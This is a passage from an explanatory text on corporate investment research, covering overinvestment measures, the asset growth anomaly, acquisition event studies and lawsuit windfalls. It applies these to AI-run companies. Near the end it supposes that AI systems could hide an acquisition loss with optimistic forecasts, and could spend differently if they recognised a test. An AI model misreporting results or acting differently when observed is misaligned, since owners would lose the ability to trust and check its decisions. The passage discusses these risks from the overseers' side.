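V/P is meant to measure a company's prospects, but it depends on the share price. *Investment behavior, observable expectations, and internal funds* notes that Tobin's q can be a poor measure when share prices are a noisy guide to companies' worth, and the same applies to V/P. If temporary enthusiasm doubles the value of the shares in the earlier example to $300 million, V/P falls from 0.74 to 0.37 and predicted investment rises. A company that spends heavily because its investors are overexcited may then show little or no overinvestment.

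Economists disagree about how much of the link between cash and investment would remain if they could measure opportunities properly. Some studies that tried to correct for the errors in q found no link. CFA Institute's *Investment and Cash Flow* (2017) summarizes later research that did find one. The researchers argued that the usual measure of cash flow, profit plus depreciation, misstates the cash a company has available to invest. After they corrected it for items such as deferred taxes and profits that part-owned companies had not paid over, their results contradicted the theory that investment depends only on opportunities. These results are a reason to take the link seriously, but financing constraints could still explain it.

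The maintenance estimate is another weak point. Richardson accepted that depreciation will not suit every company and is a poor guide to the cost of keeping research up to date. If maintenance in the example costs $60 million instead of $50 million, new investment is $45 million, free cash flow is $30 million and overinvestment is $5 million. Changing this one accounting estimate lowers the overinvested share from 37.5% to about 17%.

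### When the whole industry overinvests

The residuals from a regression of this kind average zero across its sample, as Richardson noted. If every company in the country wasted a tenth of its budget, that waste would be included in the equation's estimate of normal investment. Waste common to a whole industry would be included too, because the equation has industry effects.

Suppose that nine haulage companies each make $55 million of new investment when only $40 million is worthwhile, and that a tenth company, otherwise identical, invests just the $40 million. The industry average is $53.5 million. Compared with that average, each of the nine appears to overinvest by only $1.5 million, while the tenth appears to underinvest by $13.5 million. The oil industry of the early 1980s was close to this, so a comparison with the average oil company would have missed most of the overinvestment. The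 problem could be worse for AI-run companies if many of them used the same AI model for planning, since any bias toward buying compute would affect the whole comparison group.

The equation can also understate overinvestment that lasts more than a year, because it predicts each year's new investment partly from the previous year's. Suppose the weight on last year's investment is 0.5, and a company raises its new investment from $40 million to $60 million and keeps it there. In the first year, the measured overinvestment is the full $20 million. From the second year on, last year's higher spending raises the prediction to $50 million, so the measured overinvestment is only $10 million, even if all the extra spending is still waste.

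In a preliminary draft, *A balancing act*, Guariglia and Yang (2012) applied the method to companies listed in China between 1999 and 2010. They made some sensible changes, such as replacing past share returns with return on assets because they doubted that Chinese share prices reflected companies' real value. They also tried to separate the two explanations for the link between cash and investment. They expected investment to follow cash because of financing constraints in companies that invested less than predicted and had negative free cash flow, and because of agency costs in companies that invested more than predicted and had positive free cash flow.

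Guariglia and Yang found both patterns, and the second was stronger in companies controlled by local governments. However, the labels come from their hypotheses, so a company with a surprise contract would still belong to the group whose spending they attribute to agency costs. They argue that using last year's figures makes it unlikely that cash flow is a proxy for investment opportunities, but last year's figures can't reflect this year's news.

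It is also difficult to use the average Chinese company in those years as a benchmark. Total fixed investment grew by an average of 22.5% a year from 1999 to 2009, and Guariglia and Yang warn of overcapacity. Their equation includes a separate effect for each industry in each year, so if an entire industry built too many factories in 2004, that effect would absorb the excess. The equation can therefore show which companies invested more than similar ones, but not whether listed companies as a group invested too much.

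### How the companies did afterward

Liu and colleagues tested the residual by looking at what later happened to companies that had a large one. They used 122,180 company-years from 1974 to 2017 and estimated the equation each year from earlier data only, so investors could in principle have made the same calculation at the time.

Richardson's equation explained about 34% of the variation in new investment. The residual contained the rest, whatever its cause. Companies invested more than predicted in 41% of company-years, by an average of 7.0% of their assets. Predicted new investment averaged 6.9% of assets, so the average excess was about as large as a normal year's new investment. Some of that excess may have been waste, but it is hard to believe that two companies in five were wasting money on such a scale.

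Liu and colleagues sorted the companies into ten groups each year and compared share returns over the next twelve months, after adjusting for five common influences on returns. They found no significant difference between the companies that overinvested most and those that overinvested least. This is only weak evidence against the method, because investors who recognize waste at once will mark the shares down at once, and later returns will then be normal. (Simpler measures of fast growth do predict poor returns.)

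The companies' later performance is more informative. Overinvestment predicted slightly lower earnings the following year. A company one standard deviation higher on the measure could expect the change in its earnings to be lower by about 0.04% of its assets. Overinvestment did not significantly predict whether a stock exchange would remove the company for poor performance within three years. A year is too short to judge a research program or a new plant, so the small effect on earnings does not show that the money was well spent. But if most of the excess had been badly wasted, more of these companies should have been in trouble after three years.

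Underinvestment was a better warning of trouble than overinvestment. Companies that fell furthest below their predicted investment earned shareholders about 5% a year less than those that fell only slightly below it. They also had weaker earnings growth and were more likely to be delisted. Some managers had probably cut spending because they knew business was getting worse.

But Liu and colleagues also found signs of agency costs. Underinvestment predicted poor returns only where shareholders with more than 5% of the shares held less of the company than was usual in its industry. Managers nobody watches closely may turn down good projects because new projects mean more work, or because they could lose their jobs if a project failed. Such managers serve themselves at the owners' expense without making the company larger, and Richardson's method gives them an overinvestment of zero.

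## Companies that grow fastest and their later share returns

Richardson's residual depends on an estimate of what a company would normally invest. *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2008) uses a cruder measure that needs no such estimate, the growth in a company's total assets over a year. Total assets include cash, unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills as well as trucks and buildings. Fast growth in total assets strongly predicted poor share returns afterward, a pattern researchers call the asset growth anomaly.

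### Sorting companies by growth

Suppose a haulier's total assets grew by 125%, from $50 million in its 2001 accounts to $112.5 million in its 2002 accounts. In June 2003 a researcher ranks all listed companies outside finance by this growth rate and divides them into ten equal groups. If there are 3,000 companies, the haulier is among the 300 fastest growers, and a rival whose assets shrank by 22%, from $50 million to $39 million, is among the 300 slowest. The researcher records each group's share returns from July 2003 to June 2004 and then sorts the companies again. *Dissecting the Asset Growth Anomaly* (Fu, 2014) reports that growth rates of 125% and −22% are typical of the two extreme groups, while the average company grew by 8.5%.

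Cooper, Gulen and Schill compared the later share returns of the slowest- and fastest-growing American companies from 1968 to 2003. Adjusted for broad influences on share returns, such as company size, the slowest growers' returns averaged 9.1% over the next year and the fastest growers' −10.4%, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. These averages weight all companies equally. Weighting them by market value narrows the gap to 8.4 points. *The Asset Growth Effect in Stock Returns* (Cooper, Gulen and Schill, 2015) reports that the difference lasts up to five years.

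Fu reproduced these results but disputed their interpretation. When an exchange delists a failing company, the standard monthly data often omit the final loss, which averaged 38.3% in his sample. In the slowest-growing group, 9.6% of companies were delisted for poor performance within a year, compared with 2.67% of other companies. On those figures, the omission overstates the slow growers' return by about 3.7 percentage points a year and other companies' by about 1 point. Once Fu included the missing losses, the slow growers no longer did significantly better than most other groups.

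The fast growers' returns were still poor after this correction, and this result matters more here. But Fu found that outside financing accounted for 105.5 of the 125 points of growth in the top group, and that 87% of its companies had recently issued a large amount of shares or debt. Earlier studies had shown that companies do badly after such issues. When he subtracted the growth from outside financing, the remaining growth did not reliably predict returns.

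Jensen's theory is about companies that can expand without raising money from investors. Most companies in the top group had recently raised money from investors, so the theory fits them poorly, even if they wasted that money.

### Three explanations for the gap

One explanation is that managers waste money on expansion and investors are slow to notice. Waste that investors recognized at once would not lower later returns. If so, the gap in returns should be widest in companies whose managers have plenty of cash and little supervision.

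Another comes from *q-theory*, named after Tobin's q, in which a company invests until one more dollar of investment adds only a dollar of value. Watanabe, Xu and colleagues (2012), in *The asset growth effect*, set out a simple two-period version, in which a well-run company chooses its investment so that

R = (Π + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + λ × I/K)

R is one plus the cost of capital, and I/K is investment as a share of existing capital. The numerator is what a dollar of new capital yields after a year, counting both the profit it earns, Π, and the part that has not worn out, 1 − δ. The denominator is the cost of adding that dollar of capital, including the disruption of expanding quickly, which λ measures.

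Suppose two companies each earn 25 cents per dollar of capital, lose 10% of their capital to wear each year and have a λ of 0.5. The first has a cost of capital of 8%, so it should invest about 13% of its capital. The second company's owners require only 5%, perhaps because its business is safer, so it should invest about 19%. After wear, the companies grow by 3% and 9%. The faster-growing company then returns 5% to its shareholders and the slower one 8%. Each group of shareholders gets the return it agreed to accept, and neither company has wasted anything.

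Fast-growing companies may also have lower later returns because their best projects run out as they expand, or because a risky opportunity becomes a safer working asset once the company has built it. Under any version of this explanation, the gap in returns between fast- and slow-growing companies should be clearer where share prices are accurate, because returns there follow risk more closely.

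Another possible explanation is that investors expect past growth to continue and pay too much for the shares. *Overreaction to growth opportunities* predicts that, if so, the effect should be stronger in young, growing companies than in mature ones, and after several years of growth in a row. The managers may have done nothing wrong, and may even have helped their existing owners by selling new shares at an inflated price. Suppose a company is worth $100 million, but its shares trade for $150 million in total. It sells $30 million of new shares, which gives the buyers a sixth of a company now worth $130 million, or about $21.7 million. The new shareholders lose about $8.3 million, and the old ones gain it. Later returns will be poor even if the company invests the $30 million sensibly.

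| Explanation | Quality of the investments | Where the gap should be widest |
|---|---|---|
| Waste that investors notice late | Poor | Companies with surplus cash, little debt and weak supervision |
| Low cost of capital (q-theory) | Good | Markets with accurate share prices; companies that find it costly to expand |
| Extrapolation of past growth | Good or poor | Growing companies, after long runs of growth or in optimistic markets |

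### What the evidence favors

The best evidence that waste explains the poor returns was published before the anomaly was named. In *Capital Investments and Stock Returns*, Titman, Wei and Xie (2004) found that companies that sharply increased their capital spending, a narrower measure than total assets, later had poor returns. As Jensen's theory would predict, the effect was stronger in companies with higher cash flows and less debt, and it was significant only in periods when hostile takeovers were less common, not during the takeover wave of the 1980s.

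The result for cash and debt also fits poorly with q-theory. In the formula above, returns and investment should be more closely linked in companies that find it hard to expand or raise money, which is probably not true of a company with plenty of cash and little debt. The result for takeovers is weaker evidence, because it rests largely on one wave of takeovers in a decade when much else changed. However, Cooper, Gulen and Schill similarly found that the gap they measured narrowed when outsiders were watching companies more closely.

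They also found that the gap widened after the stock market had risen strongly, which better fits extrapolation, the explanation they preferred. Wen (2014), in *Essays on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, adds evidence from the American market as a whole. When companies' total assets had grown quickly, analysts made more optimistic forecasts, which they later had to lower, and earnings disappointed more often. Investors who had knowingly accepted a low return should not have been disappointed this way.

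Watanabe and colleagues tested the explanations in 42 markets outside the United States, using data from 1982 to 2010. Within each country, shares of the slowest-growing companies beat those of the fastest-growing by an average of 3.5% a year, far less than the American figure. The gap was larger in developed markets and in markets where share prices reflected more information about individual companies. It had no clear relation to how well a country's laws protected investors or how reliable its companies' accounts were. Strong legal protection should have narrowed the gap if wasteful managers were the main cause, and accurate pricing should have narrowed it if investors' mistakes were. The researchers concluded that q-theory was the more likely explanation.

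This is a serious problem for the waste explanation, although laws are only a rough guide to how closely anyone supervises a particular company. Companies in developed markets can also raise outside money more easily, and Fu found that outside financing explained most of the fast growers' poor returns.

The size of the American effect is hard to explain with q-theory. In Fu's data, which run to 2013, the fastest growers returned an average of only 0.20% a month, or about 2.4% a year, when all companies counted equally. Short-term US government debt paid more over the same period, and investors are unlikely to have knowingly accepted a lower return from small, fast-growing companies than from the Treasury. When Fu weighted companies by market value, the fastest growers returned about 5% a year, which is easier to reconcile with q-theory but still low for shares. Investors' mistakes therefore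 probably explain part of the gap, especially among small companies. Waste may contribute in companies with a lot of cash, but evidence from other countries makes it unlikely to be the main cause.

### Growth that is not investment

All three explanations assume that growth in total assets measures investment, and it often does not. Suppose the freight company with $10 million to spend starts the year with $50 million of assets. Ignoring wear on its existing trucks, its choices would have these effects:

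| Use of the $10 million | Growth in total assets |
|---|---|
| Pay it all to the owners | 0% |
| Leave it all in the bank | 20% |
| Buy $4 million of trucks and $6 million of servers | 20% |
| Rent $6 million of compute and pay out $4 million | 0% |

A company that hoards cash therefore looks the same as one that buys equipment. If it spends the cash on servers a year later, the purchase doesn't change its total assets, because the servers replace the cash. Rented compute never appears in total assets, because accountants treat the rent as a running cost.

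*The use of asset growth in empirical asset pricing models* (Cooper, Gulen and Ion, 2024) shows how much the measure of growth matters. It examines two leading statistical models of share returns, both published in 2015. Each includes an "investment factor", roughly the difference in return between slow-growing and fast-growing companies. Both models measure growth by total assets, although the theory behind them is about investment.

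In Cooper, Gulen and Ion's 2018 draft, one of the models left 5 of 35 known patterns in share returns unexplained when it used asset growth. It left 15 unexplained when they replaced asset growth with capital spending, 14 with a measure that included intangible investment, and 8 with a factor based only on short-term assets other than cash, which are mostly unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills. The other model left 21 unexplained with asset growth and did slightly worse with either capital spending or the broader measure. In the final version, Cooper, Gulen and Ion (2024) found that most of the useful information in asset growth came from unsold goods and customers' unpaid bills. They suggested that asset growth works so well because it reflects changes in the cost of raising money from shareholders.

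These tests measured how well a model explains returns across the market, so they don't show why any one company grew. But they weaken the link between the anomaly and empire-building. A company's assets also grow when unsold goods accumulate because customers stop buying, or when customers can't pay their bills, and a manager trying to build a bigger company wouldn't want either to happen.

### Whether the effect has lasted

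Once researchers publish a pattern in share returns, investors can trade on it, which tends to shrink it. *What Useful Alphas?* (2026) found that the median published anomaly earned about 0.48% a month through 2005 but only about 0.19% afterward. The 2018 draft found that asset growth still predicted returns in data extended to June 2016, but most of the years covered were before 2008.

A more recent figure has the same problem. Morningstar's *Why the AI Spending Spree Could Spell Trouble for Investors* reports that companies with fast-growing balance sheets returned 8.4% a year less than cautious ones from 1963 to 2025. The number comes from Kai Wu of Sparkline Capital, which sells funds based on his findings. It matches the 8.4 points in the 2008 study by coincidence. The 63-year average is weak evidence about the last 17 years, because a gap of 11.5% a year through 2008 and no gap since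 then would produce the same 8.4%.

### One company instead of thousands

Several writers have used this evidence to warn about the companies building AI data centers. The finance professor Athanassakos, in *Before investing in high asset growth firms, consider the evidence*, thinks investors considering their shares should first look at the history. The investment firm GMO (2026) also finds the record of past investment booms discouraging, but notes that some analysts think these companies have to spend the money because the technology their businesses rely on is changing.

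The average return of hundreds of companies is a poor predictor of any one company's return. Suppose that fast growers fall short of normal returns by an average of 10 percentage points a year, and that a single company's return typically varies around its average by 50 points. Then about 42% of fast growers will do better than normal in a given year. With 300 companies whose returns are independent, the group's average varies randomly by about 3 points, so a 10-point shortfall is easy to detect. Detecting the same shortfall in one company with the usual confidence would take about a century of returns. Studying a handful of data-center builders instead would help only slightly, because their returns all depend on the demand for AI.

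Sorting companies by growth also puts a tenth of them in the top group every year, whether or not any has overinvested. Even a certain forecast of poor returns would not show that a company's managers had acted in their own interest, because the cause could be a low cost of capital or overoptimistic shareholders.

Fast asset growth is still a sensible reason to read a company's accounts more closely, starting with which assets grew and who supplied the money. If the company sold new shares to buy trucks, the next thing to check is whether the shares were overpriced. If it put surplus cash into projects that earn less than the cost of capital, Jensen's explanation becomes much more plausible. Slow asset growth is less reassuring than it may seem, especially for an AI-run organization. In the table above, the freight company that rents $6 million of compute has no asset growth, even though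 it spent most of its surplus on its own planning systems.

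## The acquisitions of 1998 to 2001 and what share prices say about buyers

A company can also grow by buying another company. Listed companies announce large purchases on a known day, so researchers can measure how investors respond over a few days instead of waiting years to see how the purchase turns out. These studies provide some of the best-known evidence that companies waste surplus cash. But a buyer's share price can also fall because investors have learned something about the buyer.

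### How an event study works

An *event study* compares a share's return around some piece of news with the return it would probably have had without the news. A common way to predict that return is

Predicted return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, such as the 200 trading days ending about a week before the announcement. They then choose an *event window*, often the three days from the day before the announcement to the day after. The abnormal return is the actual return over those days minus the predicted return.

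Suppose a haulier with a market value of $20 billion announces that it will buy a rival for $4 billion. The haulier's α is zero and its β is 1.2. Over the three days, the market rises 1% but the haulier's shares fall 3.8%.

- Predicted return: 1.2 × 1% = 1.2%
- Abnormal return: −3.8% − 1.2% = −5%
- Change in shareholders' wealth: −5% × $20 billion = −$1 billion
- Loss per dollar spent: $1 billion ÷ $4 billion = 25 cents

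If the rival was worth $3.2 billion before the offer, its shareholders gain $0.8 billion. That gain comes from the buyer's shareholders, so the two groups together lose only $0.2 billion.

One such result is weak evidence, just as one company's yearly return is. If the haulier's shares typically move about 3.5% over three days for unrelated reasons, they would fall 5% or more by chance about one time in 13.

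### Small average gains and a $240 billion loss

Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz (2003), in *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?*, studied 12,023 completed acquisitions by listed American companies. Their dollar figures are three-day changes in the buyer's market value, in 2001 dollars, not adjusted for the stock market's overall movement. They found that adjusting for it made little difference to the largest losses.

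| Period | Acquisitions | Amount spent | Change in buyers' market value | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1990 | 2,182 | $483 billion | −$4 billion | +0.6% |
| 1991–1997 | 5,705 | $939 billion | +$24 billion | +1.6% |
| 1998–2001 | 4,136 | $1,992 billion | −$240 billion | +0.7% |

Buyers' shareholders lost 12 cents per dollar spent on acquisitions in 1998–2001, compared with about 0.9 cents in 1980–1990. Yet the average abnormal return was positive in all three periods, which is possible because the average gives every buyer equal weight, regardless of size. If nine companies worth $100 million each gain 2% and a tenth company worth $100 billion loses 5%, the average return is +1.3%, but shareholders as a group lose almost $5 billion.

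The loss came from 87 of the 4,136 deals. In each of them, the buyer's market value fell by more than $1 billion, and together they cost shareholders $397 billion. Buyers in the other deals gained a combined $157 billion. The 87 deals were 2% of the acquisitions but accounted for 43% of the money spent.

Moeller and colleagues ruled out several innocent explanations for the losses. Share prices were volatile in those years, but in 83 of the 87 cases the fall was too large to be an ordinary movement for that company. Some announcements coincided with other bad news, but the remaining deals still accounted for losses of more than $300 billion. Where the company being bought was also listed, the sellers' gains did not make up for the buyers' losses. Buyers and sellers together lost $134 billion in 1998–2001, whereas they had gained $12 billion in 1980–1990.

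### Buyers with good records

Most of the companies behind the 87 deals were experienced buyers. Their other acquisitions in the two years before the first billion-dollar loss raised their market value by a total of $20 billion, and those in the two years after reduced it by $110 billion. Moeller and colleagues suggest that some of these companies kept buying after they had run out of profitable acquisitions.

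The definition of the two periods explains part of the contrast. A company's deals before its first billion-dollar loss can't include a loss that large, so its record up to that point will tend to look good. The later deals weren't limited in this way, and many came after share prices peaked in 2000.

Kathleen Fuller, Jeffry Netter and Mike Stegemoller (2002) also found that companies that made at least five purchases within three years had lower returns on the later purchases than on the first. But returns can fall even if every purchase is equally good. Suppose each of five purchases adds $10 million to a buyer's value. When the company announces the first, investors conclude that each of the other four is 90% likely to follow, so the market value rises by $10 million + 4 × $9 million = $46 million. Each later announcement then adds only the remaining $1 million.

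There is also evidence that some companies are persistently good at buying others. Andrey Golubov, Alfred Yawson and Huizhong Zhang (2015) found that the buyer's identity explained as much of the variation in returns as all the recorded characteristics of the buyers and deals combined. However, chance can produce much of this result. If all buyers were equally skilled and each made three purchases, luck would still make their averages differ, and those averages would appear to explain about a third of the variation. A better test of skill is whether companies that did well in their early purchases also do well in later ones.

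### Surplus cash and weak oversight

Jensen's theory predicts that companies with plenty of cash and few good uses for it will make the worst acquisitions. Lang, Stulz and Walkling (1991), in *A Test of the Free Cash Flow Hypothesis: The Case of Bidder Returns*, tested this on successful tender offers, in which a buyer makes its offer directly to the target's shareholders. They used Tobin's q to separate buyers with good investment opportunities (high q) from the rest (low q). Buyers with more cash flow had significantly lower returns in the low-q group but not in the high-q group. This fits the theory, and it would be hard to explain if investors simply disliked purchases by companies with a lot of cash.

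Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, looked at accumulated cash instead of yearly cash flow. Cash-rich companies were more likely to attempt acquisitions, and when they did, their shareholders lost seven cents for every dollar of excess cash held. These companies more often bought unrelated businesses, and their targets were less likely to attract other bidders. Besides the share price losses, operating performance declined abnormally after these mergers.

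Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2007) compared buyers by how many defenses they had against takeovers. Investors reacted worse to purchases by companies with more defenses. Managers who are hard to remove may be freer to expand the company for their own benefit, although companies with many defenses may also differ in other ways.

The deals of 1998–2001 fit this account badly. The companies that lost the most had no more cash than other buyers, and their Tobin's q was unusually high. Only 18 of them had a q below the median for buyers that year. *Tobin's q, agency costs and corporate control*, which covers 704 takeovers from 1972 to 1987, had found higher returns when the buyer had a higher q than its target. A high q may have reflected good opportunities in the earlier period and overpriced shares in the late 1990s.

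Jensen later argued that overvalued shares give managers too much freedom. A company with overpriced shares can issue more of them to pay for acquisitions, so it doesn't need surplus cash. The telecommunications company WorldCom grew this way. Overenthusiastic investors, like the shale producers' lenders, do little to restrain managers.

Later studies also disagree about cash. In *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (2018), Lie and Liu examined 2,785 purchases of listed companies from 1985 to 2015, compared with 487 in Harford's study. Like Harford, they found lower returns for buyers with more cash, but only when the buyer paid entirely in shares. For those buyers, holding an extra 10% of assets in cash went with an abnormal return about 0.6 percentage points lower. Among buyers that paid in cash, the amount they held made no significant difference. Cash-rich companies did not make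 more acquisitions than others.

If surplus cash led managers to waste money, the effect should be clearest when they spend the cash. Lie and Liu think investors were reacting instead to the possibility that managers considered their company's shares overpriced, which a company may reveal by paying in shares when it has plenty of cash. They found no sign that cash-rich buyers had worse operating performance over the following two years.

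Gao and Mohamed (2018), in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions*, report that cash-rich buyers did better than other buyers over 1984–2012 as a whole. They did worse from 1984 to 1993, as in Harford's study, but better afterward, mainly among companies that had difficulty raising money elsewhere. Such companies may have saved up because they expected good opportunities. The overall result contradicts Lie and Liu's, perhaps partly because Gao and Mohamed measured only cash above a predicted level, while Lie and Liu measured all of it. Gao and Mohamed also found some evidence that cash went with worse acquisitions in companies with weak governance. Surplus cash alone is therefore a poor warning sign, but it is more informative when nobody can easily stop the managers from spending it.

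### What investors learn about the buyer

In the 87 large-loss deals, buyers' shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar of the purchase price. Overpaying for a company can lose at most the purchase price, so the rest of the loss must have come from something else, such as harm to the buyer's existing business or investors' lower estimate of what that business had been worth all along.

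Suppose investors value a company at $30 billion when it is really worth $24 billion. It buys a business worth $3 billion and pays with new shares equal to a tenth of the existing ones. The announcement makes investors realize their mistake. The combined company is worth $27 billion, and the original shareholders own 1 ÷ 1.1 of it, a stake worth about $24.5 billion. An event study would show a loss of about $5.5 billion, although the purchase raised the true value of the original shareholders' stake by about $0.5 billion, at the sellers' expense.

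Withdrawn offers help test whether the purchase itself was bad or the announcement exposed an inflated share price. If the purchase was bad, the buyer's shares should recover when the deal is called off, but if the shares were overvalued, they should not. Moeller and colleagues found only six withdrawn offers that had caused billion-dollar losses. The shares regained about as much as they had lost in two cases, did not move significantly in three, and fell sharply in one. The 87 buyers' later returns fit overvaluation better. A portfolio that added each company after its announcement lost 53% from January 1998 to the end of 2002, while one of similar companies in the same industries lost 14%. If investors had merely overreacted to the announcements, the shares should have rebounded.

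Share prices can also understate the loss from a bad deal. If investors already think there is a 60% chance that a company will make a purchase that loses $100 million, its market value will already be $60 million lower, and will fall by only another $40 million when the purchase is announced. A company known for wasteful acquisitions could therefore have small abnormal returns. Gao and Mohamed tried to adjust for this by estimating how likely each acquisition had been.

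Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, go further and argue that announcement returns are an unreliable measure of what investors expect a deal to be worth. Ben-David's account of the published version, which covers more than 47,000 announcements from 1980 to 2018, reports that returns had essentially no relation to how deals turned out. The researchers checked whether buyers completed the deal, whether they later wrote down the value of what they had bought, and how their operating performance changed. These measures were consistent with one another but not with the share-price reaction.

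Microsoft's shares, for example, rose by 2.25% around its purchase of CyberX for $160 million in 2020, adding $33.5 billion to its market value. Investors can't have thought that CyberX was worth 200 times its price. Microsoft's shares rose by a similar 2.42% when it announced the $68 billion purchase of Activision Blizzard two years later. In 91% of 140 acquisitions by Cisco, the network-equipment maker, the change in Cisco's value was also larger than the price it paid. Across the whole sample, the size of the dollar change in the buyer's value followed the buyer's size 6 to 13 times more closely than the deal's size.

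A simple model could predict results from facts known at the time, such as the relative size of the deal, the form of payment and the buyer's debt. Over five years, the shares of buyers that the model ranked highest beat those it ranked lowest by 8–11%, whereas ranking by announcement returns produced a gap of less than 3%. Some accepted findings may therefore be wrong. For instance, NBER's *Big Firms Lose Value in Acquisitions* reports that buyers did better when they bought private companies than listed ones. But when Ben-David and colleagues sorted deals into 16 types, the type with the best announcement returns had the worst later results.

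The three measures of success also have faults. A company can complete a bad deal, and managers have some influence over when they admit that a purchase has lost value. Still, it is hard to see why three such different measures would agree and all fail to reflect what investors had noticed. The $240 billion is a fair measure of what buyers' shareholders lost over those few days, but not of how much the buyers wasted on acquisitions. The same doubt applies to any evidence on q, cash and takeover defenses that depends on announcement returns.

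### Judging a buyer that has no share price

A charity, a government agency or a privately owned AI-run company has no traded shares, so nobody can run an event study on its purchases. They can be judged by their results instead, though these take longer to appear. Suppose the owners of a private haulier let its AI systems buy a warehouse company for $50 million. The systems forecast that the warehouses will earn $5 million a year indefinitely. At an 8% cost of capital, those earnings are worth $5 million ÷ 0.08 = $62.5 million, so the purchase has a net present value of +$12.5 million. Three years later, the warehouses are earning only $3 million a year and seem likely to stay at that level. They are therefore worth $37.5 million, and the haulier has lost $12.5 million.

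Before blaming the purchase, the owners should compare the warehouses with similar businesses. If profits have fallen by 40% throughout the industry, the forecast may have been reasonable. Lie and Liu make this kind of comparison by matching each buyer and target with a company in the same industry with similar cash holdings. They warn that earnings are hard to predict, that managers may adjust reported profits around a deal, and that the accounting rules for acquisitions can distort the comparison.

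Accounts may also show the loss directly. When a company pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth, accountants record the difference as *goodwill*. If those assets were worth $35 million, the haulier's accounts would show $15 million of goodwill, which the haulier should now write down by $12.5 million. That write-down depends on a new forecast of the warehouses' earnings. If the AI systems that recommended the purchase also make the forecast, they could hide the loss by predicting a recovery, so the owners need someone else to make the forecast.

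Before the haulier pays, its owners can ask whether anyone else offered a similar price, since Harford found that cash-rich companies' targets attracted fewer rival bidders. They can also keep the original $5 million forecast where the AI systems can't alter it. After a dozen purchases, they could compare forecasts with results to see whether the systems are usually too optimistic, and whether their largest errors come in years when the company has the most cash to spend.

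## What a retained dollar of cash is worth, and what payouts prevent

The studies of cash-rich buyers compared companies that had chosen, for good or bad reasons, to save money. A better test would be to give companies money they had not planned for and watch what they did with it. Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) came close to this in *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* by studying eleven American companies that won large sums in lawsuits.

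### Eleven companies that won lawsuits

The researchers started with 110 companies that newspapers had reported as winning or losing lawsuits between 1980 and 1986. They dropped every case in which the award might have changed the company's prospects, for example because the company still made the product in dispute. They also dropped small awards, companies with incomplete records and companies that had lost. In the eleven remaining cases, the award compensated the company for past harm. Four companies had sued AT&T for shutting them out of parts of the telecommunications market, often over products they no longer sold. The median award, after taxes and legal fees, equaled 22% of the company's assets.

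Researchers struggle to separate the effect of cash from that of better prospects in regressions, even those that include Tobin's q. Abel and Panageas (2020), in *An Analytic Framework For Interpreting Investment Regressions*, show that q becomes a distorted measure when a company can't raise outside money, and that the estimated effect of cash flow on investment is then positive. An award for a discontinued product brings in cash without signaling better prospects, so researchers can compare the company's decisions before and after it.

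These companies also had few good uses for the money. Their median q was 0.52, so investors valued the typical company at about half the recorded cost of its assets. Managers who served the shareholders should have returned most of the award, even if they sometimes had trouble raising outside money. Blanchard and colleagues compared this prediction with a theory in which managers mainly want to keep the company independent and under their own control.

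| Decision | If managers serve shareholders but outside money is scarce | If managers want independence | Median result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the existing business | No change | No change or a small rise | Rose by 6% of the award |
| Acquisitions | Few, if any, in new lines of business | More, especially in new lines of business | 101% of the award |
| Closures | More | More | Rose from none to 4% of assets |
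| Dividends | Higher | No change | No change |
| Buybacks | From all shareholders | From large shareholders who might interfere | 29% of the award, mostly from large shareholders |
| Long-term debt | No change or lower | Could go either way | Rose by 15% of the award |
| Pay of the top three executives | No change | Higher | Rose by 16% of the award |

(The results are separate medians, and companies could spend borrowed money too, so they don't add up to 100%.)

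Some of the companies bought businesses far outside their experience. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. UNC, a uranium producer, went into pilot training. The buybacks often removed shareholders who could have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo paid more than the market price to buy out its largest shareholder, which was planning to raise its stake to 45%. Howell, an auto parts maker, bought out several members of the founder's family, and the chief executive, the founder's son, raised his stake from 30% to 53%.

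Not all of the money went into expansion. Conrac, another telecommunications company, closed and merged factories at a cost equal to 96% of its award. Closing a business can be expensive, since the company has to pay off workers and clean up sites, so a company short of cash may keep a bad business open. Jamesbury, an equipment maker, built a plant for new products, and its market value rose by more than the award. Jamesbury may have had a good project that it could not previously pay for, although it also did badly on the study's later measure of performance.

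That measure compared each company's value after three years with what it would have been had the company earned 10% a year on the money it spent on research, equipment and acquisitions. The median company was worth $31 million less. But the comparison covered all such spending, and the median award was $8.9 million, so most of the shortfall can't have come from the windfalls. With different assumptions about how much a company needed to spend to maintain its value, the median loss was about $55,000.

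Three companies that made no significant acquisitions were taken over within three years. The researchers suggest that a manager who leaves money in the bank attracts a buyer who will waste it, so even a fairly loyal manager may prefer to spend it first. Three cases are too few to establish this, and the study of eleven companies had no comparison group to show how similar companies without awards would have behaved. Still, it is hard to explain why loyal managers of companies with such poor prospects would raise their own pay and leave dividends unchanged.

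The owners of an AI-run organization could run a better version of this test. Suppose a trucking company has ten depots, each with its own AI systems. The owners choose five at random, give each an extra $1 million, and compare the spending of all ten a year later. If the five depots spent an average of $0.7 million more on compute than the others, that would show that the systems put most of the extra cash into compute. The owners would still need to find out whether the compute paid off, since the depots might have had good projects waiting. They should also not announce the test, because the systems might spend differently if they recognized it.

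### Pricing an extra dollar of cash

Over the three days around the court's decision or the settlement, the median company's market value rose by only 15% of its award. Investors may have expected managers to waste the rest, but they may also have expected the award before it came. Faulkender and Wang (2006), in *Corporate Financial Policy and the Value of Cash*, developed a method for estimating the value of cash from a much larger set of companies. It compares a year's share returns with the change in cash over the same year:

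r − R = γ₀ + γ₁(ΔC/M) + γ₂(C/M)(ΔC/M) + γ₃L(ΔC/M) + other terms + ε

Here r is the company's share return, and R is the return on a group of companies of similar size and with a similar ratio of accounting value to market value. ΔC is the change in the company's cash, and M and C are its market value and cash at the start of the year. L is debt as a share of debt plus market value. The other terms cover new financing and changes in earnings, other assets, research spending, interest and dividends.

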